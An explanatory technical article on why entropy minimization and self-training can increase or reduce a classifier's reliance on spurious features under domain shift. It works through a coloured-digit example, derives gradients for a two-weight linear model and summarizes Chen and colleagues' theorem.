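# How entropy minimization and self-training can increase reliance on spurious features under distribution shift

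## What do entropy minimization and self-training do, and what makes a feature spurious?

Entropy minimization and self-training are methods for improving a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, using unlabelled data. A classifier normally learns from examples labelled with the correct class, but labelling is slow and expensive, while unlabelled data is usually plentiful. Both methods therefore use the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing labels. Entropy minimization adjusts the classifier to make its predictions on the unlabelled data more confident. Self-training treats the predicted classes as true labels and trains the classifier on them.

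Much of the interest in both methods comes from cases where the data distribution changes after training. A source classifier is trained on labelled examples from one distribution, the source domain, and then adapted to another, the target domain, which supplies only unlabelled examples. The aim is to raise target accuracy, the share of target examples classified correctly, but measuring it requires target labels. If the source classifier is partly right for the wrong reasons, those reasons also affect its confidence and predicted classes, and adaptation can either strengthen the fault or remove it.

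### Shape, colour and the word "spurious"

Coloured digits will serve as a running example. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) divided the digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and tinted each image by splitting its brightness between two colour channels. In their source domain, the dominant colour is the one assigned to the image's class in 80% of images and is random in the other 20%, so it matches the class about 90% of the time. In the target domain, it is random in every image. A classifier that used only the dominant colour would therefore be about 90% accurate in the source domain and 50% accurate in the target domain.

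The shape of the digit is the signal feature, x1, which predicts the label in both domains. The tint is the spurious feature, x2, which predicts the label in the source domain but is statistically independent of both the label and the shape in the target domain.

That is a narrower use of "spurious" than usual. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or through a third variable, as Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation on practical grounds, because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person would not have used it, or it did social harm. A correlation can be spurious in the statistician's sense and still be useful for prediction.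 The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so neither causes the other, but a model could predict tides tolerably well from the brightness. Here, "spurious" means that a feature fails on new data. This depends on which two domains are compared, so the source data alone cannot show that the tint is a bad feature.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, which a model may or may not use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for cases where a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Its example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background of the photograph. For the digits, one could measure a model's reliance on the spurious feature by recoloring the same handwritten 7 in a range of tints and recording how much the prediction changes. Average accuracy over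 all images can hide this reliance, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the combinations of class and spurious attribute. The worst group might be waterbirds photographed on land, or high digits in the tint that used to go with low ones.

### Entropy minimization

With two classes, a classifier typically computes a raw score, the logit t, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the first class. A logit of zero means even odds. The further the logit lies from zero in either direction, the more confident the prediction. Binary entropy measures the uncertainty that remains:

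H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 the two terms are 0.095 and 0.230, which sum to about 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At p = 0.6 they are 0.306 and 0.367, which sum to about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 at even odds. The formula doesn't use the true label, so we can compute entropy on unlabelled data, but a wrong prediction has the same entropy as a correct one made with equal confidence.

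Used for adaptation, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from the weights of the source classifier.
2. Feed it unlabelled target examples and read off the predicted probabilities.
3. Average the entropy of those predictions.
4. Compute the gradient, that is, how the average would change with each weight, and move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new weights.

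In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio introduced entropy minimization in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* for a setting without distribution shift, where a few labelled and many unlabelled examples come from a single distribution. Their criterion rewards a good fit to the labelled examples and subtracts λ times the entropy of the model's predictions on the unlabelled ones, where λ sets how much the unlabelled data count. Unlabelled inputs provide information about the labels only if one assumes some link between the two. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little, because earlier theory had found unlabelled examples most informative in that case.

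In geometric terms, entropy minimization assumes that the boundary between classes should run through a region with few data points. Points near the boundary have logits near zero and high entropy, so moving the boundary from a dense region into a gap lowers the total entropy. This seems promising for the coloured digits, because a good measure of shape would separate the images into two clusters, while the target tints follow a bell curve with no gap along the colour axis.

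Grandvalet and Bengio tested entropy minimization on pairs of bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 set-ups, the error was 14.1% with the entropy term and 14.9% without it, compared with 10.4% for a model given every label. They also tested a case that breaks the assumption, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. The entropy term did no harm there, because cross-validation (tuning on held-out labelled examples) reduced λ almost to zero. That safeguard needs labels from the target domain, which has none, and a classifier that relies on tint would still do well on held-out source examples.

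Later users of the method justified encouraging confidence differently, on the grounds that more confident predictions are more often right. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found this only partly true in *The Entropy Enigma*. They adapted an image classifier on noisy photographs after discarding every photograph it had initially classified correctly. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when nothing was discarded, so the improvement does not depend on starting with correct predictions.

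A model can also reach near-zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with full confidence, a failure called collapse. This differs from reliance on colour, where the model still uses both classes but divides the images between them by the wrong feature.

### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Self-training is older. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data, and describe it as a wrapper that fits around any ordinary training procedure:

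1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Let it predict classes for the unlabelled examples, and keep the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. These are the pseudo-labels.
3. Add those examples to the training set as if the pseudo-labels were true.
4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set and go back to step 2, until no unlabelled example remains or none passes the threshold.

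The confidence threshold relies on the same assumption that data form clumps separated by gaps. If most mistakes are near the decision boundary, discarding low-confidence predictions removes most of the wrong labels. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies heavily on the model's confidence, which may itself be biased. This matters for spurious features because a carelessly written 5 in a strong "low digit" tint can pass even a very high threshold with the wrong label.

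Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, adapted the idea to neural networks and dropped both the threshold and the separate rounds. The network trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. Each unlabelled image's pseudo-label is the class with the highest predicted probability, recomputed at every weight update. Because early pseudo-labels are poor, the unlabelled part of the loss has zero weight for the first 100 passes through the data, and its weight then rises gradually until pass 600. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, pseudo-labels reduced the error from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee justified the method by the low-density argument and described it as equivalent in effect to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy term. Consistent with this, pseudo-labels reduced the average entropy on the unlabelled digits from 0.0349 to 0.0067 in a run with 600 labels.

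Both methods are still used, mostly to update deployed models on incoming data. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) treats pseudo-labels and entropy minimization as variants of one family. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes both for models that recognize emotion in speech, where a more slowly updated copy of the model supplies the pseudo-labels.

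### A model small enough to follow by hand

To see what happens to a spurious feature, it helps to strip the classifier down to two weights. In the linear model that Chen and colleagues analyse, the logit is

t = w1·x1 + w2·x2

with the predicted class given by its sign. In the running case, x1 measures how much the shape looks like a high digit, and x2 how far the tint leans to the side that went with high digits in the source. A source classifier trained where both features helped will have both weights above zero. Reliance on the spurious feature is then the size of w2 relative to w1. (Chen and colleagues let x1 and x2 each stand for many features at once and assume that x2 follows a bell curve centred on zero in the target. One number for each is enough to see the mechanism.)

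They also replace entropy by a simpler function, the surrogate loss exp(−|t|), which is largest at the boundary and shrinks as the logit moves away from it. They describe the two as equal up to a constant factor. That holds over a moderate range of logits and fails beyond it, as direct calculation shows:

| Probability of predicted class | Distance of logit from zero | Entropy | Slope of entropy | Surrogate loss |
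|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.993 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

Entropy is about equal to the surrogate at p = 0.6, three times as large at p = 0.9 and six times as large at a logit of 5, and the ratio keeps growing roughly as 1 + |t|. The slope of a loss determines how strongly it pushes an example's logit. The surrogate's slope is the same size as the loss itself, so it pushes hardest on the least certain examples, whereas entropy is flat at t = 0 and barely moves an example on the boundary. Both functions still decrease as the logit moves away from zero. When Chen and colleagues trained on the surrogate with two-class coloured digits, the true entropy also fell and adaptation had the same effect. The surrogate therefore shows the direction of change fairly well, but is less accurate about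 its speed.

Doubling both weights doubles every logit and lowers the loss without changing any predicted class, so an optimizer could keep lowering the loss forever just by scaling up the weights. Chen and colleagues prevent this by dividing the weights by their length after each step, so that w1² + w2² = 1. One weight can then grow in magnitude only if the other shrinks.

Suppose a source classifier has w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 0.6, and the target data consist of a single image, a clearly written 7 in a mildly "low digit" tint, with x1 = 2 and x2 = −1. Its logit is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the classifier correctly calls it a high digit. The surrogate loss is exp(−1) = 0.37. With a step size of 0.1, the gradient step adds 0.1 × 0.37 × 2 to w1 and subtracts 0.1 × 0.37 × 1 from w2, giving 0.874 and 0.563. Rescaling gives 0.84 and 0.54. The classifier is now more confident about this 7 and relies less on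 colour.

### When the two algorithms are the same

Pseudo-labelling would have made exactly that step. Let s be the sign of the current logit, so that s is the pseudo-label, +1 or −1. Training on it under the exponential loss means minimizing exp(−s·t) with s held fixed, and the gradient with respect to the weights is

−exp(−s·t) · s · x

At the moment of labelling, s is the sign of t, so s·t equals |t| and the expression becomes −exp(−|t|) · s · x, which is the gradient of the surrogate loss. The two algorithms therefore pass through the same sequence of weights if they start from the same weights, use the same step size and rescale in the same way, and if the pseudo-labels are refreshed before every step. Chen and colleagues prove this for the average over the whole target distribution.

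The result explains how self-training can change a classifier that already agrees with all of its own pseudo-labels. Amini and colleagues remark that pseudo-labelling all the data at once would give back a classifier that performs like the original. If the loss only counted errors, there would be none to correct and the weights would not change. But the exponential loss, and the logistic loss that most classifiers use in training, also reward agreement by a wider margin. This reward for extra confidence changes the weights, and entropy minimization includes the same reward explicitly.

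How closely self-training matches entropy minimization depends on the loss. *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) shows that hard pseudo-labels, which name a single class, give exactly exp(−|t|) under the exponential loss. Under the logistic loss, they don't give entropy. A prediction at p = 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, but an entropy of 0.33. Under squared loss, they pull every logit towards +1 or −1, and so penalize confidence beyond that point. For models trained with the usual cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to any number of classes), *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (Goyal, Sun and colleagues) shows that a soft pseudo-label, which keeps the predicted probabilities, gives a loss equal to entropy. The gradient has to include the label's own dependence on the weights, because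 if the label is a frozen copy of the prediction, the two already match and the gradient is zero. Lee's equivalence is therefore best read as a claim that both methods push towards confidence, though they distribute the push differently across examples.

Most versions of self-training relabel the data only a few times, each time after training a new model until it converges. The labels can therefore become outdated between rounds. If an image crosses the decision boundary halfway through a round, entropy minimization immediately starts pushing it further into its new class, whereas the old pseudo-label keeps pulling it back. Chen and colleagues compared 3, 6 and 30 rounds of self-training on a ten-class version of the coloured digits, with total training held at 300 passes through the data. Entropy minimization reached better target accuracy in the same time, and they suggest using more rounds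 with less training in each. In a simulation with artificial data, self-training with 200 rounds of 50 passes each, with the least confident examples removed, still followed entropy minimization closely. Conclusions about one method therefore carry over reasonably well to the other, though the proof covers only the version of self-training that relabels at every step.

Neither algorithm uses the true label, and neither loss has a term that favours x1 over x2, so Chen and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that w2 ever shrinks. The update on the 7 above reduced the colour weight because the digit's shape outweighed its tint in the logit. For a scrawled 5 with a strong "low digit" tint, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1.5, so the logit is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and the classifier labels the 5 a low digit. The same update then increases the classifier's confidence in that wrong label, and after rescaling,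 the colour weight has risen from 0.60 to 0.67. A real target domain contains images of both kinds, in proportions that depend on how clearly the digits are written, how strongly they are tinted, and the source classifier's initial weights.

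## How can lowering entropy raise the weight on a spurious feature?

The clearly written 7 and the scrawled 5 changed the colour weight in opposite directions, so the effect of adaptation on a whole target domain depends on an average over its images. Under the surrogate loss, a gradient step on one image changes w2 in proportion to

exp(−|t|) · sign(t) · x2

The product sign(t) · x2 is positive when the tint matches the class that the model predicts, and negative when it doesn't. So if w2 starts above zero, an image raises w2 whenever its tint matches the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. The factor exp(−|t|) gives the most weight to images near the decision boundary.

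### A classifier that uses only colour

In the simplest failure that Chen and colleagues describe, w1 = 0. The logit is then w2·x2, which doesn't depend on shape, and target accuracy is 50% because the tint is independent of the class. If w2 is above zero, the tint matches the predicted class on every image, so the update from every image raises w2. All the logits move away from zero and the loss falls, but no predicted class changes.

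Since x2 follows a bell curve centred on zero, the logit does too. Let s now stand for the spread (standard deviation) of the logit, which is |w2| times the standard deviation of x2. Positive and negative logits contribute equally, so the average loss is twice the positive half:

L = 2 ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dt

Completing the square turns the exponent −t − t²/2s² into s²/2 − (t + s²)²/2s². What remains under the integral is the upper tail of a bell curve centred on −s², which gives

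L = 2 · exp(s²/2) · Φ(−s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Spread s of the logit | Mean distance of logit from zero | Average loss | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.34 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.19 | 0.19 | 50% |

For large s the loss is roughly 0.8/s, so it keeps falling, but more and more slowly. The result doesn't depend on the surrogate or the bell curve, because doubling w2 doubles every logit's distance from zero, and each image's true entropy falls as that distance grows.

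Pseudo-labels have the same effect. In a target set of 1,000 images, 500 from each class, the classifier labels about 250 of the high digits "high" and the other 250 "low", and it splits the low digits in the same way. Its pseudo-labels agree with the tint on all 1,000 images and with the true labels on about 500. Training on them pushes w2 up on every image. It doesn't teach the classifier to use shape, because each pseudo-class contains as many high digits as low ones and their effects on w1 cancel.

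Large networks can also reach similar entropies with very different accuracies. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, a method that minimizes entropy on selected test images, five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 every time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%. These photographs had no planted spurious feature, so the experiment doesn't show that the less accurate runs relied on a shortcut.

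### Longer weights or a larger share for colour

A classifier with w1 = 0 already relies only on colour, so a larger w2 makes it more confident but not more biased. If Chen and colleagues' algorithm started with this classifier, rescaling after each step would undo the growth in w2, and the classifier would never change. The example shows that increasing w2 lowers the loss, but a larger w2 is not enough to increase reliance on colour.

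Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, prove that scaling up the logits of any classifier, linear or not, drives the self-training loss to zero, provided no logit is exactly zero. Retraining on pseudo-labels without limiting the weights may therefore just return the old classifier with its logits scaled up, as Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) point out in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. In their experiments, which adapted a model through a series of gradually changing domains, accuracy on rotating digits was 88% with regularization (penalties or limits that keep a model simple) and 46% without it.

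Deep networks can also lower entropy by increasing the length of their logit vectors. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tracked a photograph classifier while it minimized entropy on images with artificial snow. The length of its logit vector rose rapidly, its predictions drifted towards one dominant class, and the model collapsed. Part of the fall in entropy during real adaptation can therefore come from growth in length, which does not by itself show which features the model uses.

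Reliance on colour rises only if w2 grows by a larger percentage than w1. If both weights grow by 5%, the predicted classes stay the same. If w2 grows by 5% and w1 by 1%, some images near the boundary switch to the class that their tint suggests. Rescaling removes only the common growth, so if w2 is still higher after rescaling, reliance on colour has risen. Chen and colleagues note that w2 is no longer guaranteed to rise once w1 differs from zero.

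### When shape also counts

Suppose shape contributes m = w1·x1 to the logit, and there are only two tints, one of which adds 1 to it while the other subtracts 1.

For a clearly written digit with m = 2, the logit is 3 when the tint matches and 1 when it clashes, so shape decides the class in both cases. The image with the matching tint raises w2 with weight exp(−3) = 0.05, while the image with the clashing tint lowers it with weight exp(−1) = 0.37. On balance, w2 falls, because the clashing tint brings its image closer to the boundary and so has more influence.

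For a scrawled digit with m = 0.5, the logits are 1.5 with the matching tint and −0.5 with the clashing tint. The clashing tint outweighs the shape, so the predicted class switches to match the tint. Both images then raise w2, with weights 0.22 and 0.61 respectively.

Comparing the losses directly leads to the same conclusion. At m = 2, the average loss over the two tints is 0.21, compared with 0.14 if the tint had no effect, so ignoring colour lowers the loss. At m = 0.5, the average is 0.41 with the tints and 0.61 without them, so using colour lowers it. The first case follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex (upward-curving) function over spread-out points is at least its value at their mean. The surrogate exp(−|t|) is convex on either side of zero but has a sharp peak at zero. When almost all the logits fall on one side, less spread lowers the loss. When they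 fall on both sides, more spread can lower it by moving them away from the peak in both directions.

The target tints actually follow a bell curve. If one recolours a single digit many times, its logits form a bell curve centred on m with spread s, and the average loss is

g(m, s) = exp(s²/2) · [exp(−m) · Φ(m/s − s) + exp(m) · Φ(−m/s − s)]

The term with exp(−m) comes from positive logits and the term with exp(m) from negative ones. Setting m = 0 gives back the colour-only formula.

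The derivative of g with respect to s shows whether more colour would help or hurt. For a bell curve, it equals s times the average curvature of the loss. Away from zero, the curvature of exp(−|t|) is exp(−|t|) itself, which contributes s·g. At zero the slope drops abruptly from +1 to −1, and this contributes −2s times the density of logits there. Together they give the expression that Chen and colleagues derive:

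∂g/∂s = s·g − √(2/π) · exp(−m²/2s²)

The s·g term favours less spread. The other term favours more, and it is large only when many logits lie near the boundary. At s = 1, the balance is as follows:

| Shape's contribution m | s·g | Boundary term | ∂g/∂s | Effect of a gradient step on w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.80 | −0.27 | rises |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.08 | rises |
| 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | about 0 | hardly changes |
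| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.10 | falls |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.01 | +0.07 | falls |

The crossing point depends on how much the classifier already relies on colour. At m = 1, a gradient step lowers w2 if the spread is below about 0.7 and raises it if the spread is larger. Training on the same digits can therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on colour if that reliance is slight, but increase it if it is already heavy.

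The formula is also symmetric in m, so the effect on colour reliance depends only on how far shape places the logit from zero. A badly written 5 whose shape clearly resembles a low digit therefore reduces reliance on colour as much as a well-written 5 does, even though the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class.

True entropy has a rounded top where the surrogate has a peak. It is concave for logits within 1.54 of zero, where the predicted class has a probability below 82%, and convex beyond that. The same two forces apply, but spread lowers the loss throughout a broad band around the boundary, which affects one of the results below.

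### Three target domains

Whether w2's share of the weight grows also depends on how w1 changes. Suppose every digit in the target domain is equally clear, so that x1 is +γ for high digits and −γ for low ones, and x2 is standard normal. The source classifier's weight vector has length 1 and equal components, so w1 = w2 = 0.707. For a high digit, the score w1x1 + w2x2 has mean m = 0.707γ, and its standard deviation is 0.707 for all digits. The classifier is correct when the tint does not outweigh the shape, which happens with probability Φ(γ).

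A gradient step changes w2 by the step size times −∂g/∂s, and w1 by the step size times −γ·∂g/∂m, where

∂g/∂m = exp(s²/2) · [exp(m) · Φ(−m/s − s) − exp(−m) · Φ(m/s − s)]

This derivative is negative for every positive m because moving the centre of the logits away from zero lowers the loss. So w1 grows in all three domains before rescaling. The table gives the changes per unit of step size, and then w2 after a step of size 0.1 and rescaling.

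| γ | Target accuracy | Average loss | Change in w1 | Change in w2 | w2 after one step (from 0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66% | 0.60 | +0.055 | +0.315 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.50 | +0.275 | +0.128 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.30 | +0.527 | −0.104 | 0.676 |

At γ = 0.4, w2 grows almost six times as fast as w1, so the classifier relies more on colour after the step. Its next predictions then follow colour more closely, so the next step favours colour again. After about 50 such steps, w2 is roughly 0.97 and target accuracy has dropped from 66% to 54%, while the average loss has fallen from 0.60 to 0.53.

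Every high digit in this domain has a shape score of +0.4 and every low digit −0.4, so a classifier that used only shape would be right on every image. But its logits would all be 0.4 or −0.4, giving an average loss of 0.67. The colour-only classifier has a lower loss, 0.52, even though it is right only half the time. Its true entropy is also lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.67 for shape. So even an optimizer that found the lowest point of the loss would end up with the colour-only classifier.

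Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, found the same loop with pseudo-labels in a simulation with 5 signal coordinates and 20 spurious ones that predicted the source labels perfectly. The source classifier has a weight of 0.5 along the useful signal direction and about 4.5 along the spurious direction, which by their formula gives a target accuracy of 52%. Self-training slightly lowered this accuracy. In their proof, the pseudo-labels follow the spurious feature, training on them increases the spurious weight, and normalization then shrinks the signal's share. When the signal starts out sufficiently stronger, the same steps increase its share instead.

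At γ = 1, the gradient increases w2 in absolute terms but reduces it relative to w1. A step of 0.1 raises w2 by 1.8% and w1 by 3.9%, so after rescaling the classifier relies less on colour than it did before the step. Someone who tracked only the value of w2 before rescaling would conclude that the bias was getting worse. As the share of colour falls, fewer logits lie near the boundary and the boundary term weakens. After about 13 steps, w2 has dropped to 0.56 and accuracy has reached 93%. From then on, the gradient lowers w2 directly.

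At γ = 2, it does so from the start, because most logits lie on the correct side of zero, where the loss is convex. There, the tint mainly adds spread, which raises the average loss.

Repeating the calculation with true entropy gives smaller changes. w1 and w2 change by +0.020 and +0.124 at γ = 0.4, +0.118 and +0.098 at γ = 1, and +0.367 and +0.031 at γ = 2. The share of colour moves in the same direction as before in all three domains. But at γ = 2, w2 now rises slightly, because entropy's rounded top covers more of the logits than the surrogate's peak does. By γ = 3, w2 falls under true entropy as well. The surrogate therefore predicts the share of colour more reliably than the absolute size of colour's weight.

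### Why accuracy alone does not settle the direction

Whether self-training harms or helps a classifier does not depend only on its target accuracy, which is 66% for the harmed classifier in the table and 84% for the helped one. If the source classifier in the γ = 0.4 domain has a shape weight 2.5 times its colour weight, its target accuracy is also 84%. A step of 0.1 then increases w2 by 6.3% and w1 by 1.8%, so reliance on colour increases, whereas it decreased at the same accuracy in the γ = 1 domain.

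These two classifiers make the same decisions on the same images and differ only in the unit used to measure shape. Multiplying every shape score by 2.5 changes γ from 0.4 to 1, and dividing the shape weight by 2.5 keeps the decisions unchanged. Gradient descent, however, is sensitive to the choice of unit. When shape scores are small, a given change in w1 moves the logits much less than the same change in w2, so raising confidence through colour takes a smaller weight change than raising it through shape. In a neural network, training sets the scale of the internal features, and nothing guarantees that the reliable ones will be large.

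Oymak and Gulcu isolate this effect in data where the two classes meet without a gap, so that all the inputs together form a single bell curve in every direction. One gradient step from zero weights, using squared loss on the old classifier's pseudo-labels, gives a new classifier whose weight in each direction is the old weight multiplied by the variance of the data along that direction, up to a common factor. In their model the signal direction has the larger variance, so the step helps. By the same formula, a spurious feature with the larger variance would gain instead. If the new classifier is trained to convergence, it points in exactly the same direction as the old one, so high-variance directions gain no advantage.

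A gap in the data can mislead in a similar way. Oymak and Gulcu give an example where the classes separate along one axis but the data has a wider gap along the other. Maximizing the data points' distance from the boundary then splits the data at the wider gap, which is unrelated to the classes. The tints in the coloured digits have no such gap, but those in a target domain printed in two distinct inks would.

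Real digits also differ in clarity, so the overall change in w2 is an average over many values of m. At a spread of 1, one digit with an unreadable shape (m = 0) raises w2 about as much as three digits with m = 2 lower it. Offsetting that increase takes about 25 digits with m = 5, because the loss is almost flat that far from zero. So an isolated cluster of very clear digits, however large and accurately classified, may do little to limit w2.

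## Can a confident and mostly accurate source classifier still become more biased?

The classifier can become more biased if it is extremely confident about nearly every target image and uncertain about the rest. Chen and colleagues use this case to show that a low initial loss is not enough to prevent the bias from growing. Very confident predictions contribute almost no gradient, so a few uncertain ones can determine which way the weights move.

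### The same accuracy, opposite outcomes

Suppose 90% of the target digits are so clear that shape contributes +10 or −10 to the logit, always with the correct sign. The other 10% are smudged beyond recognition, so shape contributes nothing. The tint spreads each digit's logits with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier gets the clear digits right and guesses the smudged ones from their tint, which is right half the time, so target accuracy is 95%.

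The formulas for g and ∂g/∂s give an average loss of 0.00005 and a derivative of +0.00003 for a clear digit, and a loss of 0.70 and a derivative of −0.45 for a smudged one. Weighted by group size, the average loss is 0.07 and the derivative is −0.045, so a gradient step raises w2.

Now suppose shape contributes only ±2 for the clear digits. Accuracy is still 95%, because the tint would have to move a logit by four standard deviations to change a clear digit's class. But each clear digit now has a loss of 0.15 and a derivative of +0.076, which is enough for the clear digits to outweigh the smudged ones.

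| | Clear digits at ±10 | Clear digits at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Average loss | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Derivative from clear digits | +0.00002 | +0.069 |
| Derivative from smudged digits | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Total derivative | −0.045 | +0.024 |
| w2 after one step of size 0.1 and rescaling (from 0.500) | 0.503 | 0.485 |

(The last row takes x2 to have a standard deviation of 1 and the weights to have length 1, so w1 starts at 0.87.)

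Of the two classifiers, the one with a third of the other's loss becomes more biased. The direction of the change reverses when the clear digits are at about ±2.4. True entropy gives smaller derivatives with the same signs, −0.010 and +0.006, although the average entropy starts at about 0.07 nats in one case and 0.40 in the other.

If adaptation continues with the clear digits at ±10, w2 rises from 0.50 to about 0.82. It settles there because the model has lost enough confidence on the clear digits for their gradients to counteract further growth. The ratio of w2 to w1 has grown two and a half times, yet accuracy measured with target labels is still 95%, because the clear digits remain far from the boundary and the smudged ones never had a readable shape.

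The damage shows up if the smudged digits retain a faint trace of shape. Suppose shape initially contributes ±0.5 to their logits, with the correct sign. The source classifier then gets 84% of the smudged digits and 98.4% of all digits right. Adaptation takes w2 to about 0.79, and accuracy on the smudged digits drops to 67%. Overall accuracy drops only to 96.7%, which largely hides the harm because nearly all of it falls on the smudged digits.

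Colour's share of the weight can rise even when the undecided group is much smaller than 10%. With the clear digits at ±10, about one unreadable digit in 1,200 is enough.

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, describe the same imbalance in general classifiers. The entropy gradient falls to zero as the predicted probability approaches 1, so less certain examples dominate training, which they call reward collapse. They tested a correction that gives confident examples more influence. When they adapted image classifiers to one type of corrupted photograph at a time, the correction raised accuracy from 40.0% to 43.7% for one network and from 53.1% to 54.0% for another. They also softened the predictions by dividing the logits by a temperature, and found that the best temperature was higher when the source model was more confident on the target data. The worked example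 is consistent with this, since a temperature of 5 reduces the clear digits' logits from ±10 to ±2, and the first step then lowers colour's share. But Ma and colleagues planted no spurious feature, so their accuracy gains do not show that reliance on one fell.

### Why low loss can be a bad sign

Averaged over all target images, the two terms of ∂g/∂s combine into a simple rule:

∂L/∂s = s · (L − 2f₀)

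Here L is the average loss and f₀ is the density of logits at zero, which measures how concentrated the predictions are around the decision boundary. A gradient step directly lowers w2 only if L is greater than 2f₀. In the example, 2f₀ is 0.16 in both cases, while the loss is 0.07 in one and 0.21 in the other, so only the second case meets this condition.

A low loss therefore helps only if the density at the boundary is even lower, as it is when the digits vary smoothly in clarity. Suppose shape's contributions follow two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at +3 and −3, and the tint adds a spread of 0.5 as before. The loss is 0.09 and 2f₀ is 0.02, so w2 falls. With the centres at ±4, the loss is 0.03 and 2f₀ is 0.001. Moving the centres outwards lowers the density at the boundary much faster than it lowers the loss. The remaining loss comes mainly from digits of middling clarity,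 which are on the correct side of zero and have enough gradient to affect w2.

A group of digits exactly at zero breaks this pattern and does some harm even in the favourable case. With the clear digits at ±2, w2 falls from 0.5 but stops at about 0.2. As the tint's influence shrinks, the smudged digits' logits move closer to zero. This raises the density there, so the push towards colour doesn't weaken as w2 falls.

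### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 3.1, gives conditions under which w2 falls to zero. The theorem uses two terms for the shape of a distribution. A density is α-log-concave if the second derivative of its logarithm is at most −α everywhere, and β-log-smooth if that second derivative has absolute value at most β everywhere.

The logarithm of a bell curve is an upside-down parabola, and a narrower bell curve gives a sharper parabola. Together, the two conditions require the logarithm of the density to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as some wide parabola and no more sharply than some narrow one. Log-concavity rules out second peaks and flat stretches, and log-smoothness rules out spikes and sudden drops. For example, a density proportional to exp(−x² + cos x) is not a bell curve, but it satisfies both conditions with α = 1 and β = 3 because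 the second derivative of its logarithm stays between −3 and −1.

Besides the linear model and the bell-shaped spurious feature described earlier, the theorem assumes the following:

- **Signal:** The signal features form a mixture of clusters, and each cluster is log-concave and log-smooth when projected onto any direction.
- **Separation:** Some classifier that uses only the signal features has an average loss of at most τκ, where τ is the smallest cluster's share of the data and κ is a constant that depends on α and β.
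- **Signal weight:** The source classifier's weights have total length 1, and its signal weights have length at least 1/2.
- **Spurious spread:** The spurious features contribute little spread to the logit. Chen and colleagues suggest that a variance bound of 0.03 or less can work, depending on α and β, which means a standard deviation of at most 0.17.
- **Initial loss:** The source classifier's own average loss on the target is also at most τκ.

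If these hold and the step size is small enough, the length of w2 falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, this also holds with high probability if the number of unlabelled examples is proportional to 1/ε⁴. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 therefore doubles the number of steps but requires about 10,000 times as many examples.

The lump of smudged digits violates log-smoothness, because all its probability sits at one point. Smoothness alone would not exclude every such minority, though. If the smudged digits formed a bell curve of width 1 around zero, the average loss would be 0.05 and 2f₀ would be 0.07, so w2 would still rise. The factor τ excludes this case, because an average loss of at most τκ means that no cluster can have a loss above κ, and the smudged cluster's loss would be 0.49. A classifier therefore cannot meet the theorem's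 conditions by being very confident on the large clusters if its loss on a small one is too high.

### How the proof works

The proof has to show that the loss exceeds the boundary effect, and it does so by following a single cluster of signal contributions.

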